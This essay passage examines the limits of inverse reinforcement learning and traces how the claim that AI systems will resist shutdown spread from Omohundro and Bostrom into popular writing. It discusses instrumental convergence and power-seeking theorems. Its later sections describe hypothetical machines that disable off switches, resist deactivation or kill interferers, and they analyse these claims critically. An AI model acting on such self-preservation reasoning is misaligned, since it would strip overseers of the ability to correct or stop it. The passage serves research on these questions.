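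This part of the argument is close to a proof. It requires a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express such basic operations briefly, because somebody could invent a language in which the true description of Harriet was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that a realistic account is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a learner that favours simplicity would prefer the wrong answer. They argue for this second claim but label it a conjecture.

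They argue that a realistic account must describe in detail how people fall short of rationality. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of that effect, and of every other bias, in every situation. Writing it would also require settling disputes about which choices count as mistakes.

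The first claim is enough to support the paper's title. If Harriet's preferences and their exact opposites are equally simple, we can't use simplicity to choose between them, even if the conjecture turns out to be false.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which it cannot get from behaviour alone. Their poker example shows how easily people make such assumptions without noticing. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards. Bob bets with great confidence, and she calls. She may want his money and think, given the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call fits both desires, even though they are exact opposites in this game.

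Knowing how Alice reached her decision could reveal her goal, if one goal would have led her to reason from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. But an observer who looked inside her head would have to work out which processes represented the cards and which represented Bob, and that raises the same kind of problem. Most people would watch how Alice behaved on other occasions. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this works in practice, because observers already share many assumptions about other people.

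### A slightly wrong model of a person

Designers are much more likely to give a machine a sensible model of human behaviour that is wrong in some ordinary way than one that treats the anti-rational Harriet as a serious possibility.

Suppose Harriet passes a bakery on her way to work and buys a pastry on 95 mornings out of a hundred, though she has told her friends she wishes she didn't. With the noise level set to 1, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a pastry a value about 2.9 higher for her than going without, and treats the five mornings she bought nothing as mistakes. Another thousand mornings at the same rate would only make Robbie more confident in that figure. His model is misspecified, because it allows for random lapses but not for temptation.

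If she sometimes takes a longer route to avoid the bakery, a better model could use the detour as evidence that she would rather not buy the pastry, and her purchases as evidence that she gives in when she gets close. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Evans and colleagues built learners of this sort in 2015, which infer preferences together with short-sightedness and similar biases. But such a learner can find only the biases that its designers thought of.

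Any inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm has to assume some relation between what people want and what they do. In *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think the true relation is too complex for any simple model to capture fully. Whether IRL is safe to rely on therefore depends partly on how large an error in the model it can tolerate.

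*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward function but differ in patience, represented by discount rates that the learner has to estimate. In a toy environment with two experts, the researchers found a reward function that reproduced the behaviour for every pair of discount rates that they tried, so a learner with the wrong rates could not have detected the error. About 40 percent of these reward functions did badly on new tasks, by their measure. Across their test environments as designed, only the correct discount rates could explain the experts' behaviour, so additional data can sometimes expose this kind of mistake.

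### How far reasonable assumptions go

People routinely work out what their friends want, using far less data than these theorems assume. They don't seriously consider that a friend who always orders coffee might hate it. Researchers could give a machine the same common sense, and several methods are designed to do something similar.

Ramachandran and Amir combine prior knowledge with observed actions to assign a probability to each possible reward function, so the learner never has to settle on one. Suppose Robbie starts out thinking that hurry and trees are equally likely. Harriet's walks before the bridge leave the odds even. If she then takes the High Street, and he thinks she picks her preferred route nine times out of ten, the odds become nine to one in favour of hurry. He might also start out believing that a roughly rational Harriet is a million times more likely than her mirror image.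 Both predict the same behaviour, so the odds stay at a million to one however long he watches, which is good enough for most purposes.

Simple assumptions can be useful even when they are false. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presents a method for noisy and imperfect behaviour and applies it to real-world driving and route choice. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of this family tacitly assume that people are short-sighted. Drivers plan ahead, but a model that is wrong about how they think can still predict their routes in a familiar city.

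Another approach is to keep all the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli) describes a recent shift towards estimating this whole set and postponing the choice of a single function. A choice becomes necessary when a machine has to act somewhere new, because reward functions that explain the same behaviour may recommend different policies there. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) addresses this problem by using a centroid, a kind of average of the candidates.

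Averaging the two candidates for Harriet's commute after the bridge opens gives −2.5 for the park and −5 for the High Street, so Robbie should choose the park. She loses 10 points by this if she is in a hurry, but she would lose 15 on the High Street if she likes trees. The choice is sensible when both candidates are equally likely, but Robbie still doesn't know which route she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann would not object to most of this. They say their result is "no reason for despair" and hope that a few assumptions about people, together with enough data, will suffice. Robbie's million to one is the kind of assumption they call for, since he did not get it from watching Harriet. They disagree with anyone who thinks a powerful enough learner could do without such assumptions.

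It is easy to agree on assumptions that rule out a woman who always does what is worst for her, but harder to agree on ones that settle whether a pastry is a treat or a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by the psychologists Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A designer who has to decide which of Harriet's choices are mistakes therefore can't always rely on common agreement.

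Common sense about people is also most reliable in situations that people have been in before. An assistant that plans Harriet's commute mostly deals with roads, buses and bad weather, and it can learn a good deal about her preferences there from her past choices. But a robot like Robbie, with abilities that she lacks, can bring about things that were impossible in every environment where it watched her. Harriet has never been able to turn the sky orange, so her behaviour gives Robbie no direct evidence of what she would think of it. Robbie would have to rely on existing assumptions about people, or ask her.

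## How was learning goals from behaviour explained to general readers?

Russell explains inverse reinforcement learning to general readers on pages 190 to 193 of *Human Compatible*, starting with the ways people already measure preferences. Economists offer their subjects choices, and companies do the same with paint colours and pizza toppings. Before amputating a limb, an oncologist might ask how a patient weighs mobility against life expectancy. But these methods mostly cover single choices between things whose value is obvious. Russell wants machines to learn which whole future lives people would prefer, so the machines have to watch what people do over time.

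### A walk to the supermarket

Early in 1997, Russell was talking with two colleagues, one who studied the wing motions of fruit flies and one who ran cockroaches on a small treadmill. They hoped to use reinforcement learning to train a simulated insect to move like a real one. The method requires a reward function, and none of them knew what a fly or a cockroach was trying to maximise.

The answer came to him on the way from his house in Berkeley to the supermarket. The road runs downhill, and decades of minor earthquakes have left the paving uneven. He noticed that he was lifting his feet a little higher than usual and planting them less stiffly. He realised that he and his colleagues had the problem backwards, because they already had the behaviour and needed to find the reward. (He didn't know then that the economist Thomas Sargent had studied a similar problem in the late 1970s, under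 the name "structural estimation of Markov decision processes".)

Russell noticed that his gait changed when the ground changed, but he doesn't point out that such a change can help an observer tell his goals apart. Someone who watched him only on smooth pavement could suppose that he was saving energy or that he was avoiding a fall, since an ordinary walk does both. On broken paving the two aims conflict, and a man who lifts his feet higher is spending energy to avoid a stumble. Amin and Singh later studied how to resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching the same person in more than one environment.

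### Two promises on one page

On page 191, Russell says that IRL algorithms could explain how animals behave and "predict their behavior in new circumstances". He wonders how a cockroach would run on a bumpy treadmill that sloped sideways. He then says there are "formal guarantees that the algorithms work", meaning that they can learn enough about an entity's preferences to behave "just as successfully as the entity they are observing".

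Russell's endnote cites Abbeel and Ng, whose algorithm matches an expert's average feature totals but doesn't necessarily find the true reward. Their theorem guarantees only performance, though a reader could easily assume that it covers the prediction too. With their algorithm, a simulated cockroach could run about as well as a real one on the treadmill where researchers had watched it. On a level treadmill, the gait that saves the most energy might also be the steadiest. If the treadmill tilts, the animal may have to choose between saving energy and staying steady, and a learner that never found out which mattered can't predict what the animal will do.

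Russell's wording is defensible, because he guarantees only that the algorithm will behave as successfully as the original. But "enough information about an entity's preferences" suggests that the algorithm succeeds by discovering what the entity wants, when it can succeed with a reward function quite unlike the real one. He also leaves out the theorem's conditions, such as the requirement that the designer list the features that matter.

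### Harriet's window seat

In Russell's simplest description of IRL, an observer starts with a vague estimate of "the true reward function" and refines it as they see more behaviour. In his example, an airline gives Harriet a window seat, and she accepts it without checking the seat map for an aisle seat. Robbie reasons that she probably noticed which seat she had and wasn't in a hurry, so he now thinks it much more likely that she is roughly indifferent between the two, or even prefers the window.

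Russell's conclusion is careful and leaves alternatives open with an "or", but he doesn't say what happens to those alternatives as Harriet takes more flights. Suppose Robbie starts with three equally likely possibilities: she prefers the aisle, she doesn't care, or she prefers the window. If she prefers the aisle, she accepts a window seat on one flight in five because she forgets to check. If she doesn't care or prefers the window, she always accepts it.

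| Window seats accepted | Prefers the aisle | Doesn't care | Prefers the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 9% | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 50% | 50% |

Robbie's estimate becomes more precise, since he soon rules out a preference for the aisle. But he could watch her accept window seats for the rest of her life without learning whether she likes them. He would learn more if the airline once gave her an aisle seat and she swapped it.

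### Better than the pilot

Russell considers Pieter Abbeel's work on model helicopters the most striking use of IRL. Expert pilots can make them loop, spiral and swing like a pendulum. Replaying a pilot's recorded control movements doesn't work well, because conditions are never quite the same twice and the same movements can end in disaster. The algorithm instead learns "what the human pilot wants", in the form of constraints on the helicopter's path. Russell says it flies even better than the expert, who reacts more slowly and constantly makes and corrects small mistakes.

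The helicopter story is a good way to show general readers why a machine might infer a goal instead of copying movements. But the goal here is a path through the air. The algorithm could learn to loop perfectly without learning why the pilot wanted to fly that path, what he would give up to do it, or whether he would mind looping over a crowd.

The helicopter task also avoids the hardest part of learning from people, which is deciding what counts as a mistake. Everyone agrees that a wobble in the middle of a loop is a mistake, so the designers can safely have the machine remove it, but there is no such agreement about Harriet's morning pastry. The helicopter's success is therefore poor evidence of how well IRL would work on her diet.

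Brian Christian's chapter on inference in *The Alignment Problem* covers both the helicopter experiments and the ambiguity of rewards, so the ambiguity is evidently not too technical for a popular book.

### The limits Russell names

Russell writes on page 192 that IRL makes "some simplifying assumptions". One of the two he describes is that the machine will adopt the reward function it learns. That is fine for flying a helicopter, but a robot that watches Russell's morning routine should learn that he wants coffee without starting to want it itself. The Future of Life Institute kept this caveat in an article on his work, explaining that "we don't want robots drinking coffee". Writers probably keep it because it is short and funny.

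The other assumption is that the person acts optimally, as if the robot weren't there. Russell imagines a robot learning surgery from a human expert. A surgeon teaching a student explains what she is doing, points out mistakes to avoid and describes what she would do in an emergency. None of this would make sense if she were operating alone, so an ordinary IRL algorithm would misunderstand it.

Russell says the coffee problem is easy to fix by having the robot treat the preferences as the human's and not its own, and he introduces assistance games to address the surgeon problem. By the end of page 193, he has described and repaired several faults of IRL, but not the ambiguity of rewards.

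In Russell's paperclip game, Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while Robbie watches. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip and a staple are together worth $1 to Harriet. In the game's solution, she makes two staples if she values a paperclip at less than 44.6¢, and Robbie responds by making 90 staples. Russell points out that Robbie "never learns Harriet's preferences exactly", but learns enough to act as if he had.

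Robbie can't tell whether a paperclip is worth 12¢ or 40¢ to Harriet, but he doesn't need to, because 90 staples is his best choice either way. The ambiguity matters when he faces a different decision, such as whether to trade one of her staples for four paperclips. If he knows only that a paperclip is worth between 0 and 44.6¢ to her, his average estimate is about 22¢. The four paperclips then seem to be worth 89¢ and the staple 78¢, so he accepts. Harriet gains a dollar if a paperclip is worth 40¢ to her, but loses 40¢ if it is worth 12¢.

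### "Eventually learn these values"

On page 200, Russell makes a much stronger claim. He says that as long as Robbie's prior allows for a paperclip being worth 12¢ and a staple 88¢, Robbie will "eventually learn these values".

This is not true in general. Harriet's choices must also differ from the ones she would make under every rival set of preferences. If she only plays the paperclip game, Robbie can watch her make two staples a thousand times and still not know whether a paperclip is worth 12¢ or 40¢. He would learn the value if he saw her accept and refuse trades at many prices. Russell begins the claim with "as a general matter", which could mean "usually", but he doesn't state the exceptions nearby.

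The omission is easy to miss because Russell goes straight on to his two-page warning about priors that exclude the truth. Readers who have just seen his frank account of one way learning can fail have little reason to suspect that there is another.

### A losing move at Go

Chapter 9 deals with real people, who are far from rational. Russell estimates that a person makes roughly twenty trillion choices about moving her muscles in a lifetime, so nobody could work out the best possible life. Most alternatives never occur to us. While he types a sentence, he doesn't consider stopping to take an online rap course, so his continued typing is poor evidence that he dislikes rap.

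Stuart Russell's main example is Lee Sedol's losing move against AlphaGo, which he had also used in his TED talk. He says Lee made the move because his ability to calculate was limited, not because he wanted to lose.

Nobody will disagree, but a player who wanted to lose and calculated perfectly could have made the same move. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this problem with their perfectly anti-rational person. Russell relies on common sense to rule out the odd explanation, but doesn't say so. Similarly, he says that if an angry Harriet slaps ten-year-old Alice, Robbie should usually attribute it to anger and a lack of self-control, not to sadism.

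Russell comes closest to explaining the source of such judgements on page 233. Children learn what other people value with "a little bit of guidance from biology", and they can use their own minds to simulate someone else's. A child can reason that if she wanted a certain thing, she would do what Mum is doing, so Mum must want it. Machines don't have this advantage. Russell nearly states here that behaviour is not enough by itself, but he presents the point as a research problem about understanding human cognition. A reader would conclude that the inference is hard for machines, but would not learn that it is impossible without some assumption about how people choose.

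### Two Alices

The clearest example of the ambiguity is envy. On page 231, Russell considers whether Robbie should give little or no weight to envy when he helps Alice and Bob. But envy counteracts caring, so an Alice who cares a lot about Bob and also envies him is "hard to distinguish" from one who cares only a little and feels no envy.

An endnote gives a formula. Without its terms for pride, it is:

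> Alice's utility = (1 + envy) × her well-being + (caring − envy) × Bob's well-being

Suppose one Alice has 0.8 for caring and 0.5 for envy, which gives a weight of 1.5 to her own well-being and 0.3 to Bob's. Another has 0.2 for caring and no envy, which gives weights of 1 and 0.2. Both weigh their own well-being five times as heavily as Bob's, so under this formula no choice between amounts of well-being could tell them apart, and "hard to distinguish" is an understatement.

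Robbie needs to tell the two Alices apart if he is going to ignore envy. If a plan takes 1 unit of well-being from Alice and gives Bob 2, then with envy removed it is worth −1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6 to the caring Alice and −1 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.6 to the other, so he should go ahead only for the caring Alice. Russell calls his formula somewhat oversimplified and notes that people mostly envy what they can see, such as status and possessions. Robbie might therefore learn something from how Alice responds to good fortune that Bob keeps hidden.

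This is an identifiability problem, but it comes forty pages after the account of IRL, and Russell never connects the two. The endnotes don't state the general limit either. The notes to chapters 8 and 9 don't cite Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, though Russell cites Armstrong for a warning about robots that keep people in coffins on heroin drips. The notes do cite Russell's 1998 paper and his 2000 paper with Ng. Both discuss the ambiguity of rewards, so a reader who looked them up would find the caveat. The book's main text only implies it, and the claim on page 200 contradicts it.

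### What "ultimate source" means

Russell sums up his approach in three principles, which he intends as a guide for researchers and not as laws for machines. The first is that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and the second is that it should start out uncertain about what they are. The third is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior" (p. 173).

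He means behaviour in a very broad sense, including speech, films, Sumerian records of copper traded for barley, and the way people arrange their homes. A visitor from space who saw a vase in the middle of a table could work out that its owners don't want it to fall off.

The principle is partly about what the word "preference" means. Russell thinks a preference that had no effect on any choice, "actual or hypothetical", would probably be meaningless. But a machine can observe only actual choices. He defines a person's preferences by which of two films of her future life she would choose after experiencing both in full, and he admits that nobody could run this test. Even a machine that knew what Harriet would do in every hypothetical situation would need assumptions to separate her preferences from her mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows.

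The principle identifies the source of the evidence but doesn't guarantee that the evidence is sufficient. Russell writes on page 177 that a machine must allow for human irrationality when it interprets choices.

In slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2017), Russell called behaviour the "best source" of information about human preferences. He later changed "best" to "ultimate", and kept that word in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. "Ultimate" is the better word, as one of his own examples shows. Harriet has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage. Her robot, Robbie, might learn from her genes that she would hate it, which he could not learn from her behaviour so far. But someone first had to discover what those genes do, presumably from how other people reacted to the fruit. The information therefore comes ultimately from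 behaviour, even though Harriet's genes are the better source for Robbie.

General readers may well take "ultimate" to mean that behaviour alone reveals what people want, and one of Russell's examples encourages this reading. He writes on page 179 that a machine watching a corrupt official won't learn to take bribes, and will instead learn that the man, "like many other people", badly wants his children to be educated and successful. But Russell has already told the reader that the official takes bribes to pay his children's university fees. A machine that saw only the bribes could just as well conclude that he was greedy. It would do better if it also saw him paying the fees, or if it already assumed that most parents want this for their children.

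### "A" reward function or "the" reward function

A small change of wording can hide the fact that different reward functions may fit the same behaviour equally well. In Russell's slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019), IRL means to "learn a reward function" by observing another agent. The word "a" leaves room for other reward functions, though a listener would have to be very alert to notice. The online summary *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* rules them out by stating that IRL observes an agent and "determines the reward function the agent is optimizing for".

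The summary's wording is understandable, since Russell also writes of "the true reward function" and says that the estimate becomes more precise. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* instead refers to several possible reward functions. It describes a robot that finds apples in a basket and works out what Alice, who picked them, might want. In principle, the robot could try every possible reward function and keep the "set of compatible reward functions" as candidates. The article is a technical account of a research method, but readers can understand the idea of several candidates without mathematics.

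A sentence for general readers could keep it too:

A machine can narrow down what you want by watching what you do, but it can't settle on one answer without assuming something about how you choose.

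## How did "a machine will resist being switched off" become a general claim?

The off-switch game was a response to an older worry. In March 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro told a conference that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took great care. His argument was informal and included no theorem. The best-known theorem on how many of a machine's possible goals would lead it to avoid shutdown came more than ten years later, when the claim was already famous. Early retellings therefore had no mathematical assumptions to leave out, but they did leave out qualifiers such as "many", "almost" and "unless".

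### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that certain drives would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He had ten minutes for his talk, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the argument in brief:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system.
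2. A powerful enough system will improve itself and remove inconsistencies that waste its resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be satisfied. In the limit, the system maximises expected utility.
3. A chess robot that is off plays no more chess, so being off has very low utility for it.
4. The robot will therefore act strongly to prevent anyone from turning it off.

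The second step is the most doubtful. Omohundro says that a system will remove its inconsistencies only if doing so doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds that an agent loses little by having incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit them. But the chess robot hardly needs this step, because any competent planner that wants to play chess will notice that it can't play while it is off.

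Omohundro later took the example further in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013). If the robot believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop him permanently. Its utility function gives no negative weight to murder, so the harmless-looking robot "will become a killer". A press release that quotes this passage, Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, is more cautious on this point, despite its lurid headline and mention of *The Terminator*. It keeps the condition that the systems are dangerous unless people design them very carefully, and it says only that a rational machine "could" behave in these ways.

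Omohundro condensed his own argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if you want to play good chess, and you can't play any when you are off, then you should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining this to friends, while some adults in his audiences stood up and shouted at him. The sentence is as short as most slogans, but it has two conditions, and "should" makes it a claim about what would serve the goal, not a prediction.

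He applies the same logic to "almost any simple goal". The "almost" excludes goals he calls perverse, such as turning yourself off, which he considers irrelevant to most real systems. They may be irrelevant to the systems people would build without thinking about the problem, but a designer can choose such a goal on purpose, as *Shutdown seeking AI* proposes.

### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form, first in his 2012 paper and then in *Superintelligence* (2014). The first of its two parts is the orthogonality thesis, which states that more or less any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final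 goal.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple machine might not have room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, not what is easy to build. He also lists the designers' intentions as one way to predict what a superintelligent machine will pursue, if they are competent enough to give it the goal they chose. The thesis is therefore not a forecast that such a machine's goals will be arbitrary, though it is easy to misread it that way. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book from the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, takes Bostrom to suppose that people *could* program a machine with stable, overriding goals, and points out that "could" is significant.

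The second part is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

Bostrom's argument about survival starts with an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. Such an agent can often do more for its goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom concludes that such agents would care about surviving "to some degree" and "under a fairly wide range of conditions". He weakens the claim further for software, since a program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular copy. A coffee robot that expects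 an identical robot to finish the errand loses little by being switched off, but it has more reason to resist if its owner plans to give the replacement a different goal.

Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and might overcome by willpower. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

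A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the danger. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine will continue as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. A small penalty for using resources would eventually make it stop, so this conclusion also holds only if the machine has no such penalty.

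*Superintelligence* contains some mathematics, including an equation for the speed of an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly become more intelligent, and a box on how a machine might learn values. But Bostrom argues in words, without a formal proof, that machines will resist shutdown. Gallow (2024), who criticizes the argument in *Instrumental Divergence*, had to make the convergence thesis more precise before he could test it.

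Gallow also shows how easily a claim can lose its hedge. His abstract quotes the book as holding that the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe. Only a footnote gives Bostrom's lead-in, "we can begin to see the outlines of an argument for fearing" this outcome, and explains that Bostrom hedges most of his claims. Most people who look up a philosophy paper probably read only the abstract, so they would miss how tentative the original was.

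### "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"

The most popular version of the argument replaces the chess robot with one that fetches coffee. Garber and colleagues credit the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to *Human Compatible*. Taken literally, the slogan is true, so the robot has a reason to stay on. But that reason may be weak, or the robot may have stronger reasons to do something else.

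Suppose a robot scores 100 points for bringing the coffee and loses a point for every second of delay. Disabling its off switch takes ten seconds. If the robot estimates a 1 percent chance that its owner will turn it off on the way, disabling the switch gains it one point on average but loses it ten through the delay, so it leaves the switch alone. It would disable the switch only if it put the chance above 10 percent. If its score depended only on whether the coffee arrived, any chance above zero would be enough for it to disable the switch.

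An article in Scientific American includes that condition, because its robot has the "sole directive" of fetching coffee. Such a robot has "a strong incentive" to disable its switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. But the article introduces the example with a broader claim, that any machine with a specific purpose has a wish to preserve its own existence, as "a logical consequence" of being unable to achieve that purpose if it is dead. A general reader is unlikely to notice the difference between a machine with a specific purpose and a machine with no other concerns.

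In *Human Compatible*, Russell goes from the incentive to the behaviour. When he describes the Robbie who is certain of the wrong value for a paperclip, he compares him to the old systems with fixed objectives, and says that Robbie won't let Harriet turn him off. The wording of the claim varies a good deal between authors, and sometimes within one paper:

| Source | Which machines | What they do |
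|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, 2008 | Sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" | They will have the drives unless someone counteracts them |
| Bostrom, 2012, introducing his thesis | "Almost any intelligent agent" | They are likely to pursue certain subgoals |
| Bostrom, 2012, stating his thesis | "Many intelligent agents" | The same |
| Bostrom, 2014, as Gallow quotes him | "A broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" | The same |
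| Scientific American | Machines with a specific purpose | They have a wish to preserve their own existence |
| Russell, 2019, page 201 | Systems with fixed objectives | They won't let people turn them off |
| Garber and colleagues, 2025 | Systems with "a wide variety of goals" | They could disable their off switches |

The claim's scope changed unevenly as it reached the public. Omohundro's abstract already had "any", though he was referring to designs, not goals. Bostrom reduced it to "many" in his official statement, a few lines after writing "almost any". Popular versions then dropped "many". The shift from a tendency to a certainty is clearer. Bostrom says agents are "likely" to pursue survival, while Russell says a machine won't let itself be turned off.

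Recent technical papers have restored some of the qualifications, though not consistently. Neth writes that "in many cases" a machine can optimise its reward function only while it is on, and so "might" have a powerful incentive to avoid shutdown. Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, begin by referring to "a wide variety of goals". They then write in their introduction that a machine would probably fail at its goals if someone shut it off, "no matter what those goals are", although a machine whose goal is to be off would be an exception.

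The stronger wording matters to Russell's larger case. If every machine with a fixed objective would refuse to be switched off, designers who want a safe machine have to look for another kind, such as one that is uncertain about human preferences. If the refusal is only a common tendency, they can also look for fixed objectives that don't produce it.

### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the argument into mathematics. They wanted to settle a dispute between researchers who expected intelligent machines to seek power and others who thought this expectation came from treating machines like people. Rohin Shah, one of the co-authors, also summarized *Human Compatible* for his newsletter.

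Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the same kind of model of states and actions that inverse reinforcement learning uses, with rewards that depend only on the state. They ask which action is best under most reward functions, rather than what a machine with one particular reward function would do.

A small example shows how the count works. A robot stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to a switch that turns it off for good. The right one leads to a hall with three rooms, a library, a kitchen and a workshop, and the robot can stay in any of them forever. It maximizes only its long-run average reward, so what happens on the way doesn't matter.

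There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four places where the robot could end up. In six of them, shutdown gets the 4, so the robot should go left. In the other 18, one of the rooms gets the 4, so the robot should go right. Three quarters of these reward functions therefore lead the robot to avoid shutdown, although none of them includes a fear of death or a wish for power.

The general result has the same form. It covers every way of rearranging a reward function's numbers among the states. If the robot can reach at least one state other than shutdown where it could stay, at least as many rearrangements make it best to end up somewhere other than shutdown as make shutdown best. If it can reach two or more such states, then for some reward functions strictly more rearrangements favor ending up somewhere other than shutdown. "Most" in the paper refers to this count.

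Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging how well the agent could do across many reward functions. If each reward in the example is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is off gets 0.5 on average. A robot in the hall can pick the best of three rooms, so it can get 0.75 on average. Going right therefore gives the robot more power in this sense, and it is also the better choice under most reward functions.

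"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also applies its result to Pac-Man, ignoring the usual score. In one position, going left means immediate death, while the other directions keep thousands of endings open. Avoiding left is best under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with eating dots.

### What the count doesn't cover

In this argument, shutdown is no less attractive in itself than any other outcome. In the example, the kitchen and being off each get the highest reward in six of the 24 cases, so the robot avoids ending up in either one equally often. If it had to choose between just those two, it would choose each in 12 cases. The difference is that the robot can walk through the kitchen and leave, but it can't turn itself back on, so it can avoid ending up off only by never being switched off.

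The result also depends on how many separate endings the model contains. Suppose the owner can store the switched-off robot in the attic, the garage or the cellar, the model treats these as three different states, and the robot can stay on in only one room. The same count then comes out 18 to six in favour of being off. Most realistic models probably have far more ways of being on than off, as Pac-Man does, but someone has to build that fact about the world into the model.

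The result also depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Turner and colleagues prove their results on shutdown for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about the next step has no general tendency to avoid shutdown. At the fork, it compares the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the hall, and each is higher in equally many of the rearrangements.

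Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but leave the proof to future work.

They also acknowledge that designers don't pick reward functions at random, which is the most important gap between the count and real machines. Designers usually try to specify a good one, so some reward functions are much more likely than others. This doesn't necessarily make the machine more likely to allow shutdown. A designer who wants coffee will normally give no reward for being off, and so chooses a reward function that sends the robot right. A designer who wants a machine that seeks shutdown can choose one of the six that send it left. In both cases, we can predict the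 robot's behavior much better from the designer's choice than from the ratio of 18 to six.

In the paper's discussion, Turner and colleagues go further, writing that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The preceding sentence presents this as something the results suggest, but a reader could easily quote the line without it. The fork example has no person for the robot to fight, and the robot avoids shutdown by turning right. Turner and colleagues add that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

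### A machine with random desires

Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis with a different model and finds less convergence than Bostrom did. He imagines a superintelligent, perfectly rational agent named Sia. Because he assumes nothing about her desires, he treats them as a random draw from all possible desires, without favouring any outcome, and asks what she is likely to choose.

Gallow first separates the claim that something would be useful to a machine from the claim that it is worth pursuing. People often run the two together when they say that a machine "will be incentivised" to do something. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, a coffee robot might be better off if its off switch were broken and still have no good reason to break it. If Sia's only desire is to bring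 someone milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would just make the person wait. Bostrom's conclusion about how machines will behave needs the second claim, which Gallow thinks doesn't follow from the first. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

Gallow then proves that if Sia makes a single decision between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. This holds even if the options are resisting and accepting shutdown, because for every set of desires that makes resisting better, an equally likely set makes accepting better.

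Biases appear when she has more options or a series of decisions. Gallow finds three:

- She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. But if Sia is a very disruptive agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.
- She is more likely to keep her desires than to change them, at least in many simple decisions. In his example, she can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and certainly take the first. She keeps them if the better of two outcomes beats a third. With independent draws from the same distribution, that happens two times in three.
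- She is more likely to make choices that allow for more choices later.

The last of these fits Turner and colleagues' result. Gallow's Sia would also turn right at the fork three times out of four, because she would compare one outcome with the best of three. But he denies that a bias towards further choices is a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. Far more plans begin with roulette than with safety, so if she commits to a whole plan in advance, she will probably play.

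The example is contrived, since staying alive usually leaves an agent with more choices, but it shows that the link between options and survival depends on the situation. Gallow also insists that "more likely" is not the same as "likely". Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

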